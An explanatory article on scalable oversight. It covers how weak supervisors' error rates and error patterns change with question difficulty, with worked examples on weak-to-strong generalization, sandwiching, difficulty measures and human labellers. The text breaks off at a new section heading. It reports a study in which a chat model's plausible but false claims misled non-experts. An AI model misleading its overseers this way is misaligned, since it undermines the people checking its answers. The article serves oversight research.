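# How the error rates and error types of weak supervisors change with task difficulty

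## Weak supervisors, strong students and the kinds of labelling error

Machine-learning models learn many tasks from labelled examples, such as a question paired with its answer, a film review labelled "positive", or two chatbot replies with the better one marked. People usually provide the labels, and the method works well as long as they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Once a model becomes more capable than the people who label its data, some labels will be wrong and nobody available will notice. Researchers call the problem of reliably supervising such a model "scalable oversight".

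The weak supervisor is the small model or non-expert person whose labels train a more capable model, called the strong student. A weak label comes from the weak supervisor and may be wrong. A gold label is one that researchers trust to be correct.

Weak supervisors make more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, and how many more has to be measured. Whether the mistakes on hard questions follow a pattern that a capable model could learn matters at least as much for the student. The error rate does not show this, because it can climb steeply with difficulty even when the errors have no pattern.

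### The weak-to-strong experiment

The usual way to study this comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. Nobody had a superhuman model to study, but pairs of small and large models were easy to get, and experiments without human labellers run quickly.

The researchers split a dataset with gold labels in half, keeping questions about the same passage together. They fine-tuned a small model on the first half with gold labels, meaning that they took a model already trained on general text and trained it further on this one task. The small model then labelled the second half, which it had not seen before. If it had labelled its own training questions, it could have repeated memorised gold labels, and the supervision would have looked better than it was. Next, they fine-tuned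 a much larger model on the small model's labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on gold labels instead. This gave the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the labels are right. The researchers gave the supervisor, student and ceiling the same test and scored them against gold labels.

Burns and colleagues ran this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the data that OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which replies people prefer. They turned every language dataset into yes/no questions. A multiple-choice question became several items, each with one candidate answer labelled as correct or incorrect. They also balanced the two classes, so blind guessing scores 50%. The weak labels on these tasks were probabilities, such as 0.7 for "yes". To count errors, one has to round each label to the answer it favours and check whether that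 answer is correct.

The headline measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one of their side experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a student built on DINO, a stronger vision model pretrained without class labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test images, the student on 64.2%, and a student trained on correct labels on 74.9%. The student therefore closed 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap, a PGR of about 0.42.

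A smaller DINO model with the same supervisor reached 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, about 0.58, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. A student with a higher PGR is therefore not necessarily more accurate. On the language tasks, the largest students often had PGRs above 0.5. On the ChatGPT preference data, PGR was usually around 0.1.

Another weakness of PGR is that a high value is poor evidence that the weak labels taught the student much, because the student may have been good at the task before any training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a similar ratio called "recovery", but measures it from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. In one of the paper's comparisons, the supervisor scored 43.1% on general-knowledge questions. The student scored 73.8% untrained, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training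 on gold labels. The paper reports a recovery of 12%. The same scores give a PGR of 83%, but the student's untrained score already gives a PGR of 81%. Recovery and PGR figures therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

Researchers still use PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 with a small supervisor and a larger student from the Qwen family, and a group of Claude models working on the same problem reached 0.97. The gain disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

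Burns and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that is more serious for the study of error types. The mistakes small models make today may differ in kind from those people will make when they supervise models more capable than themselves. The experiments cannot test this because they include no human supervisors.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design that does use human supervisors in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It "sandwiches" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could get it to. In one of her examples, researchers first fine-tune a coding model with feedback from expert software engineers, then try to match the result with a process that people who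 cannot code could carry out. Another uses translation between English and French, with supervisors who are fluent in one language and barely know the other.

In each example, the first model, which experts trained, serves as the strong ceiling, and the non-experts are the weak supervisor. The comparison is meaningful only if the experts take no part in the training that the non-experts direct. In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed a strict version of this condition, with no expert involvement at all and no data from experts.

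Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a working protocol at Anthropic. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model using the method being tested until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts join only after this, to check whether the non-experts were right. The outer loop repeats the process with improved methods. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no clinical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

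Their first experiment relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark that goes up to professional level. The other used reading-comprehension questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. The limit made non-experts of people who could have answered after reading the whole story.

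With these relaxations, no model trains on the participants' answers, so the experiment no longer has a strong student in the sense above. It can show how often non-experts make mistakes, alone or with a model's help, and on which questions, but not whether a student would copy those mistakes. Many studies with human labellers share this limit, so most of the evidence on copying comes from experiments in which models supervise models.

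### Error rates and error patterns

Suppose a researcher sorts questions into difficulty bins, groups of similar difficulty on some stated measure. A supervisor's error rate is difficulty-dependent if it differs from bin to bin. The term describes only how many labels in each bin are wrong.

Apart from how often a supervisor is wrong, its errors can be random or systematic. An error is random if nothing about the question except its bin would have helped predict it, and systematic if other features of the question do predict it. For example, a supervisor might say yes to any candidate answer that repeats a phrase from the passage, and so mislabel every false answer that repeats one.

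Researchers do not always make this distinction. In an appendix on training with easy examples only, Burns and colleagues describe doing badly on hard examples and well on easy ones as a natural type of "systematic" error. This is partly right, because anyone who can tell that a question is hard can also tell that its label is less trustworthy. Elsewhere they rightly call such errors "instance-dependent", to distinguish them from noise that affects every label with equal probability. But knowing that a label is less trustworthy is not enough to predict a wrong answer, and the student can learn something false only from wrong answers it can predict.

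Let e(x) be the probability that the weak label on question x is wrong. A student trained to match weak labels does best, over many similar questions, by giving the most common label. On a yes/no question, this is the correct answer as long as e(x) is below one half. Suppose a bin of hard yes/no questions has a 45% error rate. If the errors are random, e(x) is 0.45 for every question in the bin, so the student that fits the labels best gets every question right. If the bin has the same error rate but the errors are concentrated on a recognisable kind of question, where e(x) is above one half, the student that fits the labels best gets those questions wrong.

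This argument favours the student by assuming that it has plenty of labels and can see which questions belong together. A student with only a hundred such labels could easily miss a lean of 55 to 45. Still, when Burns and colleagues compared sets of weak labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of error, the students' results differed greatly.

A small model with fixed weights, run without random sampling, labels the same question the same way every time, so in principle the question determines every one of its errors. Random errors are therefore "unpredictable" only for a particular student with a particular amount of data. Burns and colleagues accept that, with unlimited weak labels, plain training should therefore end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) bases its explanation of the student's gain on the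 number of weak labels, and cites earlier experiments in which adding more of them eventually eliminated the gain.

What the student learns depends on its own limits as well as on the data. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse a simple mathematical case in which labels are numbers, error is the squared distance from the truth, and the student is linear and can represent only some of the possible functions. The student inherits in full the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when most of the supervisor's error falls outside what the student can represent, and 6 when it does not. This proves that the size of a supervisor's error cannot by itself determine what the student inherits, although the setting is far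 from yes/no questions and large language models.

### A pool of 1,000 questions

An invented example puts numbers on all this. A weak supervisor labels 1,000 yes/no questions, most of them easy.

| Difficulty bin | Questions | Error rate | Wrong labels | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 5% | 30 | 22% |
| Medium | 300 | 20% | 60 | 44% |
| Hard | 100 | 45% | 45 | 33% |
| All | 1,000 | 13.5% | 135 | 100% |

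Overall, the supervisor is wrong 13.5% of the time, but the hard questions, a tenth of the pool, account for a third of the errors. The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. With 300 easy, 300 medium and 400 hard questions, and the same error rate in each bin, the supervisor would make 255 errors, or 25.5%. An average error rate is therefore of little use in judging a supervisor unless one knows how hard the questions were.

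Two different supervisors could produce the hard row. The first knows the answers to 10 of the 100 hard questions and tosses a coin for the other 90, which gives 45 errors on average. The second holds a common misconception that makes it answer exactly 45 of the questions wrong, and it gets the other 55 right.

Suppose an idealized student corrects every random error and copies every systematic one, all the errors in the easy and medium bins are random, and the strong ceiling is 100%. Trained on the first supervisor's labels, the student gets everything right, so its PGR is 1. Trained on the second supervisor's labels, it copies 45 systematic errors and scores 95.5%. The supervisor scored 86.5%, so the student closes 9 points of a 13.5-point gap, and its PGR is two thirds.

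The error rate alone is sometimes enough to show that a supervisor's errors follow a pattern. A supervisor that guesses on yes/no questions is wrong about half the time, so if one were wrong on 60% of a large bin, guessing could not fully explain its errors, and something in the questions would have to be pulling it towards the wrong answer. We can't tell from a 45% error rate alone whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

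## How difficulty is measured, and how small models' errors rise with it

The invented pool of 1,000 questions came sorted into easy, medium and hard. With real questions, researchers first have to choose a measure of difficulty, and their choice affects how steeply a supervisor's error rate seems to rise. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) lists several things that can make a question hard. Answering it may take specialised training or a long time. People may feel unsure of their answer, or equally expert people may disagree even though a right answer exists. A reliable method, such as running an experiment, may also cost too much to use. A question can be hard in one of these ways and easy in the others, so researchers have come up with many measures.

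### Measures taken from people and from the question

Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of difficulty on four sets of questions. Three of the measures rely on people's judgments of the question. Grade level is the stage of schooling at which someone could typically answer the question. The expert rating runs from 1 to 3. The cognitive-skill measure uses Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from educational research that rises from remembering a fact through understanding, applying and analysing to evaluating.

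Another three are counts of the words in the question, the characters in the answer, and the reasoning steps in a solution written by a person. Question length is easy to measure but only loosely linked to difficulty. A longer question may have more premises to combine, or it may just contain more of the information needed to answer it.

Chess puzzles are rated by players' results, not by opinion. On lichess.org, each attempt counts as a game between the player and the puzzle. Solving the puzzle raises the player's rating and lowers the puzzle's, and failing does the opposite. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below a puzzle has about a 9% chance of solving it. Burns and colleagues treated puzzles rated above 2,000 as hard and tried cut-offs between 800 and 1,300 for the easy ones. They acknowledge that the rating covers the whole sequence of moves, while their models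 had to predict only the first, and that a puzzle people find easy can be hard for a model.

### Measures taken from models

The seventh measure in Hase and colleagues' comparison is description length under a model. They trained models on increasing amounts of data for a task, from 5 examples up to 900, and recorded the probability each model gave to the correct answer of a question outside its training data. A question counts as hard if the average probability is low. The name comes from information theory, where an improbable answer takes more bits to record. They used four models of about 7 billion parameters, so the measure identifies questions that are hard for a fairly weak model. They could then test a stronger model on those questions. They left the measure out for GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths word problems, because the four models did so badly there that the measure would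 have meant little.

To measure difficulty in language datasets that had no difficulty labels, Burns and colleagues trained models of different sizes on gold labels and tested them on held-out questions. They defined a question's difficulty as the smallest model size at which that model and every larger one answered correctly. For example, if only the second-smallest of four models gets a question wrong, the question's difficulty is the size of the third-smallest model, because the smallest model's correct answer doesn't count when a larger model fails.

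They also measured difficulty by showing GPT-4 pairs of questions from the same dataset, asking which was easier, and turning its answers into Elo scores. They checked these scores against weak models' confidence and against human difficulty labels for chess and for MATH, a set of competition problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5. The three measures agreed better on reasoning tasks such as MATH than on some language tasks, where they agreed little. GPT-4 tended to rank longer questions as harder, though some of these may be easy for small models because they give more context. The scores were probably also noisy, because each question appeared in only a limited number of comparisons.

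Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses many test-takers' answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied it with language models as the test-takers in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They took existing results from a public leaderboard, for 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset, and sorted each dataset's questions by difficulty into ten equal bins.

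### How well the measures agree

The measures often rank the same questions differently. Hase and colleagues describe the correlations between theirs as "fairly low". Kordi and colleagues report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most correlations between their model-based difficulty and the human or count-based measures were between −0.3 and 0.3. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8k. Neither relationship was consistent across datasets. The correlation with difficulty was −0.08 for the number of reasoning steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions.

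Grade level and measured difficulty sometimes disagree sharply. The hardest of the ten bins includes a third-grade science question that asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got this question wrong. The easiest bin includes a college-level question about classifying an enzyme.

*RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.34 between difficulty estimated from 35 models and difficulty ratings from a standard for maths competitions. If the relation is roughly linear, questions one standard deviation harder than average for people will be, on average, about a third of a standard deviation harder for models. A human measure of difficulty can therefore sort questions into bins with clearly different average error rates, but it is a poor predictor of how hard any single question will be for models.

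Kordi and colleagues' figures may understate the agreement for maths, because their MATH questions all come from Level 5, the hardest grade, and correlations usually shrink when the range of difficulty is this narrow. Questions from a single level also can't be used to check whether the five levels track what models find hard.

### Circular definitions of difficulty

Measuring difficulty by which models fail causes a problem when one of those models is also the supervisor. Under the smallest-size measure with four models, a question's difficulty can be the third model's size only if the second model got it wrong, because otherwise its difficulty would be lower. Questions fall in the two easier bins only if the second model got them right. The second model's error rate therefore rises from 0% in those bins to 100% in the third, whatever the questions are like.

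This happens even when the questions do not differ in difficulty. Suppose all four models guess at random on 1,600 yes/no questions. On average, all four are right on 100 questions, which go in the easiest bin. Another 100, which only the smallest model gets wrong, go in the second bin. The third bin gets 200 questions, the fourth gets 400, and the largest model gets the remaining 800 wrong. The second-smallest model is then right on every question in the first two bins and wrong on every question in the third. A fifth model that also guessed at random, but was not used to define the bins, would be wrong on about half the questions in each bin.

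Burns and colleagues used the measure to choose training questions, where the circularity does less harm. Using it to report how a supervisor's error rate rises with difficulty would be a serious mistake if the supervisor is one of the models that defined the bins.

One remedy is to use a human measure of difficulty, such as grade level or puzzle rating, which doesn't depend on any model's answers. The other is to define difficulty with one set of models and measure errors with another. As a check, Kordi and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, that had played no part in the difficulty estimates. Accuracy still fell consistently from the easier bins to the harder ones. A single model also has little influence on the estimates, because they draw on thousands of models. When the team repeated the estimate with a random quarter of the models, the order of the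 questions barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.998.

Held-out models do not remove every problem. Questions with wrong gold labels will collect in the hardest bin, because capable models will answer them correctly and be marked wrong. Kordi and colleagues looked through samples from their hardest bins and found no sign of systematic mislabelling. In GSM8k they found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of the bin. Held-out models may also fail the same questions as the original models because they learned from similar data, so the bins may describe what is hard for today's language models rather than for people.

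The better remedy depends on the supervisor. A human measure is the natural choice for studying human labellers, but difficulty estimated from other models should better predict a small model's errors. A trend that appears under both kinds of measure is more convincing than one that appears under only one.

### A formula for accuracy at a given difficulty

Item response theory describes the rise in errors with a curve. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

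P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. a is how sharply the question separates able test-takers from less able ones, and c is the chance of answering correctly by guessing.

For a question with four options, c is 0.25. With a = 1 and a supervisor of ability θ = 0, the formula gives an accuracy of about 91% at b = −2, 62.5% at b = 0 and 34% at b = 2. The error rates are therefore about 9%, 37.5% and 66%. The number of options changes these rates a great deal, even when ability and difficulty stay the same:

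| Difficulty b | Error rate, open answer (c = 0) | Error rate, four options (c = 0.25) | Error rate, yes/no (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 66% | 44% |

A supervisor that is wrong on 44% of hard yes/no questions may therefore know no more than one that is wrong on 88% of hard open questions. Comparing error rates between datasets with different answer formats is risky for this reason. Burns and colleagues' language tasks avoid the problem because they use a balanced yes/no format.

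On this curve, the error rate can't rise above 1 − c, so guessing can explain an error rate of at most 75% on four-option questions and 50% on yes/no questions. The curve is steepest where question difficulty matches the supervisor's ability. Error rates are therefore fairly flat when a dataset is far too hard for the supervisor, which then fails nearly everywhere, or so easy that it almost never fails. A steep rise shows that the dataset spans the limit of the supervisor's ability, but not whether its errors there are random or systematic.

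Estimating all these parameters can be hard. Kordi and colleagues tried versions with a guessing parameter and an upper limit on accuracy, but the estimates were unstable because different combinations of parameters can explain the same poor results. One version put questions that no model had solved in the middle of the difficulty scale. Another treated some easy questions as guessable and rated them as hard. The researchers settled on the simplest version, with a = 1 and c = 0. When every model has answered every question, this version ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them wrong.

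### Error rates by difficulty since 2024

In 2024, Hase and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with Llama-2-70b, an open 70-billion-parameter model that is now well behind the best small models. They gave it eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the model's accuracy on each whole dataset and how they defined easy and hard questions. Questions between the cut-offs counted as medium.

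| Dataset | Measure | Easy | Hard | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grade level | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 92% |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 3 | 92% |
| ARC | Cognitive skill | 1–2 | 4–5 | 92% |
| MMLU, five science subjects | School stage | High school | College | 57% |
| StrategyQA, yes/no trivia | Reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 73% |
| GSM8k, maths word problems | Reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 56% |

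For the difficulty measures based on word counts, answer length and description length, the easiest 30% of questions counted as easy and the hardest 30% as hard. Accuracy was lower on harder questions under every measure except answer length in MMLU.

The fall in accuracy varied widely between datasets. On hard ARC questions, the model got 86% to 90% right, depending on the measure, against 92% for the whole dataset. On hard StrategyQA questions, it got 66% to 68% right, against 73% overall. On hard GSM8k problems, it got 24% to 28% right, depending on the difficulty of the examples in the prompt. The overall figures include the hard questions, so the gaps between hard and easy questions are larger than these differences. Part of the contrast between datasets comes from the answer format, because GSM8k has no options to choose from. ARC was also easy enough for the model that it could answer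 most of the hard questions.

More recent measurements of small models mostly point the same way, but some of them need careful reading. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports the accuracy of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on questions from GSM8k and MATH. The paper sorts both sets together into five levels by fail rate and then gives the accuracy on each set separately:

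| Level, from easiest to hardest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8k questions | 15.6% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| Accuracy on MATH questions | 31.1% | 32.6% | 27.5% | 27.4% | 25.4% |

Accuracy falls with difficulty in both rows, apart from a small rise at Level 2 in MATH. But the model did much worse on GSM8k than on MATH, and GSM8k makes up 92% of the questions at Level 1 and only 5% at Level 5. If we combine the rows in these proportions, accuracy rises from about 17% at Level 1 to about 24% at Level 5, so the model appears to do better on harder questions. Error rates at different difficulty levels should therefore be compared using one kind of question, or the same mix of kinds at each level.

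*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) gives one figure per MATH level for Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In most rows the five figures add up to 100, so they appear to be each level's share of the model's errors rather than error rates. On that reading, Level 5 accounts for 39% of the 7-billion-parameter model's errors and 31% of the smallest model's. About 26% of the standard MATH test questions are at Level 5. If the paper used that test set, the larger model was about 1.8 times as likely to fail a Level 5 question as an easier one, and the smallest model about 1.3 times as likely. This fits the curve above, where a very weak model's error rate rises less with difficulty because it already fails many of the easier questions.

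Results from a smaller test are less regular. *A Report on the llms evaluating the high school questions* (2025) sorts questions into four difficulty levels. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 53% of the easiest questions and 63% of the hardest, and Llama-3.1-8B on 63% and 70%. Neither model's error rate rose from each level to the next. The percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each is probably based on about 30 questions. If so, Qwen's ten-point rise is three extra wrong answers, and the figures are compatible with either a steady rise or no rise.

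*UGMathBench* (2025) tested models on undergraduate maths problems and found that their average accuracy generally fell as the difficulty level rose. *PluraMath* (2026), which tests maths in languages with little training data, found a much sharper drop. Most models did fairly well on the lowest of its four levels but substantially worse on the higher ones, where only OpenAI's gpt-oss models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently scored above zero. Difficulty also depended on language, and problems in Odia, Amharic and Chuvash were the hardest even at the lowest level.

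These results make it very likely that a small model's error rate rises with difficulty when the questions are of the same kind, but they do not establish a typical size for the rise. LLaMA-3.2-3B's error rate was about 6 percentage points higher on the hardest MATH questions than on the easiest, while Llama-2-70b's was around 30 points higher on hard GSM8k problems than on GSM8k as a whole. Most of the difference between these figures probably comes from the model's ability relative to the questions, the answer format, and how widely the difficulty bins are spaced.

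### Confidence as a warning sign

Gold labels are scarce on hard questions, so it would help if we could tell from a weak supervisor's confidence where it is likely to be wrong. A supervisor is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 70%. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were "typically well-calibrated". If a supervisor is calibrated, one can estimate its error rate without gold labels. For example, if it gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to its answers on three questions, the expected number of errors is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7.

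This works only if the supervisor is well calibrated within the difficulty bin of interest, which good average calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 easy and 100 hard questions, all with 80% confidence, and gets 95 of the easy ones and 65 of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, matching its confidence, but its error rate on the hard questions is 35% rather than 20%. Burns and colleagues' supervisors also had the advantage of training on gold labels from the same dataset as the questions they later labeled. Supervisors trained on gold labels only for easy questions may be less well calibrated on hard ones.

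A second way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as weak supervisors for maths problems. They sampled ten answers to each problem, took the most common one as the label, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. Labels with higher confidence were more often correct, but their questions were also easier on average. Raising the confidence needed to keep a question lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale. It also changed the mix of topics, reducing counting and probability from 10.8% of the questions to 4.3%.

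Confidence of this kind therefore helps identify difficult questions, but it is least reliable for errors that a model makes consistently. A supervisor with a firm misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, and the method would record complete confidence. Discarding uncertain labels also leaves fewer hard questions for the student to learn from. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident labels helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped being useful at 70% to 80%.

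A model can also simply rate how hard a question looks. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics, each with a single verified answer. In a separate request, each model rated the difficulty of a problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu then divided the pairs of model and problem into four groups by rating:

| Self-rated difficulty | Wrong answers | Never solved in ten attempts |
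|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 33% | 14% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 32% | 13% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 41% | 20% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 62% | 42% |

The models could identify the hardest problems to some extent, and they failed the problems they rated hardest nearly twice as often as those they rated easiest. Their ratings were of little use for easier problems. The two groups rated easiest had almost the same error rate, with a third of answers wrong. Across all pairs, the correlation between rated difficulty and accuracy was only −0.185.

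This correlation may understate how well a single model can judge which problems are hard for it, because it pools 38 models that may use the scale differently. If a strong model rates every problem around 8 and a weak one around 3, the pooled correlation will be poor even if each ranks the problems perfectly. The models also had to judge each problem before working on it, whereas the confidence measures above come from the answers themselves.

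Akimitsu's experiment also shows how difficulty ratings can fail to reflect errors with a specific cause. He made a second version of each problem by adding an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on average. It fell most, by almost 18 points, on the problems that the models had rated easiest in their original form, and by only 6 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't get worse at it. Still, with the passage added, the models failed about half of the problems they had originally rated easiest. They also rated the altered problems as slightly easier than the originals, though this small difference could be due to chance.

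Most of these 38 models are more capable than a typical weak supervisor, and the problems are harder than those in most weak-to-strong experiments, so the results can't be applied directly to a small model labelling school-level questions. Still, given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a supervisor will recognise a question as hard whenever it is likely to answer it incorrectly.

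## How often human supervisors err on harder questions

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so most of what researchers know about people's error rates comes from experiments in which small groups answered a few hundred questions. Few of these experiments sorted the questions by difficulty. In most, the researchers kept the questions fixed and varied how much people knew about the subject, how much time they had, or whether a model was arguing for a wrong answer.

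Such experiments still bear on difficulty because, in the formula from item response theory, accuracy depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Giving a question to someone who knows less widens that gap, just as a harder question would. But the formula doesn't predict which wrong answer the person gives, which depends on the cause of the error. People who lack the knowledge or time to work out an answer have to guess, and pure guesses follow no pattern. People convinced by the same wrong argument will all give the answer it supports.

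### Non-experts alone and with a model's help

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and gave five of them MMLU exam questions. The other five answered questions about long stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and had five minutes for each. Every question had four options, so guessing at random would give an error rate of 75%. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model, then a different 100 alone. The table shows how often they were wrong.

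| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone, average | 42.8% | 51.4% |
| Non-experts alone, confidence-weighted vote | 34.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 42.8% | 40.8% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 34.4% | 33.1% |
| Non-experts with the model, average | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Non-experts with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 22.0% | 14.0% |
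| Experts, published estimates | 10.0% | 6.5% |

The expert figure in the MMLU paper is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score. The QuALITY figure comes from a team of readers who had no time limit.

These results cover only four of the five people in each group. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per task who did far better alone than the others, with error rates of 16% on MMLU and 11% on QuALITY. Leaving them out was reasonable because a sandwiching experiment needs supervisors who know less than the model. With all five people included, the average error rates for non-experts working alone would fall to about 37% on MMLU and 43% on QuALITY.

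The higher error rate on QuALITY is weak evidence of how errors rise with difficulty, because the two tasks had different participants and subject matter, and only QuALITY had a time limit. Bowman and colleagues compared the tasks but did not divide either one into difficulty bins.

The votes are weak evidence that some questions were hard for everyone. If each person working alone either knew the answer or guessed, an error rate of 51.4% would mean that they knew about 31% of the answers. If the four people had known unrelated sets of answers, at least one of them would have known the answer to 78% of the questions, and a vote that favours confident answers could have been right about 83% of the time. It was right only 50% of the time. Either the four people knew largely the same answers, or they were often as confident when wrong as when right. On MMLU, the same calculation gives 92% for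 the vote, which was actually right 66% of the time.

With the model's help, people made fewer mistakes than they or the model made alone, but they were very confident in many of the mistakes that remained. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, and 19% of those answers were wrong. These made up about 16 of the vote's 22 wrong answers on MMLU. On QuALITY, about 11 of the vote's 14 wrong answers had the highest possible confidence. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims from the model because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

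It's also unclear how much these results reflect skill in supervision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second set of conversations, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This would lower the error rate as long as people and the model know different things, but the benefit would shrink as models learn more. People may instead have sent more messages when they found a question hard, in which case the number of messages roughly measures difficulty. On QuALITY, which was timed, the length of the conversation was unrelated to accuracy.

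### Missing knowledge

*GPQA*, by Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), presents 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. People who had a PhD in the question's field, or were working towards one, got 35% wrong. Non-experts with comparable training in other fields got 66% wrong, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing would get 75% wrong.

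If we again suppose that people either knew an answer or guessed, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. The non-experts made fewer errors than they would have by guessing on every question, so guessing could explain all of their errors. But some of them may instead have found a misleading web page and confidently given the answer it suggested.

Some of the 35% expert error rate may reflect wrong gold labels. After answering, experts saw the question writer's explanation and could say that they had made a mistake. Discounting the clear mistakes they identified raises their accuracy to 74%. About a quarter of expert answers still disagreed with the gold label, either because the question was flawed or because the expert hadn't recognised a mistake. The correction isn't fully reliable either, because an expert who reads a confident explanation of the official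 answer may abandon a correct answer.

GPQA compared experts and non-experts on a fixed set of hard questions, so it gives an error rate for each group but doesn't show how those rates change with difficulty. The widely used Diamond subset is even less suitable for measuring non-experts' error rates, because Rein and colleagues kept only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection is part of the reason non-experts' error rate on Diamond is high. Researchers introduce the same circularity when they define difficulty bins by the supervisor's own failures.

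If non-experts err because they lack knowledge, they should mostly be guessing, but if many of them share a false belief, those who hold it should all give the same wrong answer. GPQA's average error rates are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Too little time

On QuALITY, people make far more errors when they are short of time, even when they have all the information they need. Reading a whole story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes. The team without a time limit was wrong on 6.5% of questions, while Bowman and colleagues' participants, who had five minutes, were wrong on 51.4%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of time, because the lower figure combines several readers' answers and the higher one is an average of individuals. Still, time probably explains most of the 45-point gap. The participant whom Bowman and colleagues left out got only 11% wrong in the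 same five minutes, and seems to have been an unusually fast reader.

These readers seem to have known that they were often guessing. Without the model, their average confidence in their QuALITY answers was 38%, although they were right 49% of the time. With the model, their confidence rose to 75% and their accuracy to 77%. If lack of time mostly leads readers to guess, their confidence should be low. But hurried readers can also use shortcuts, such as matching phrases, and make predictable errors.

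Time pressure may also make people more willing to take advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment in which people estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with advice from an AI system. Their reliance on the advice averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (following it completely), with 280 estimates in each condition. The difference is small and purely descriptive, and the experiment varied time, not the difficulty of the samples. If the effect is real, hurried people with an adviser will guess less and repeat more of the adviser's mistakes.

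### Persuasion by a wrong answer

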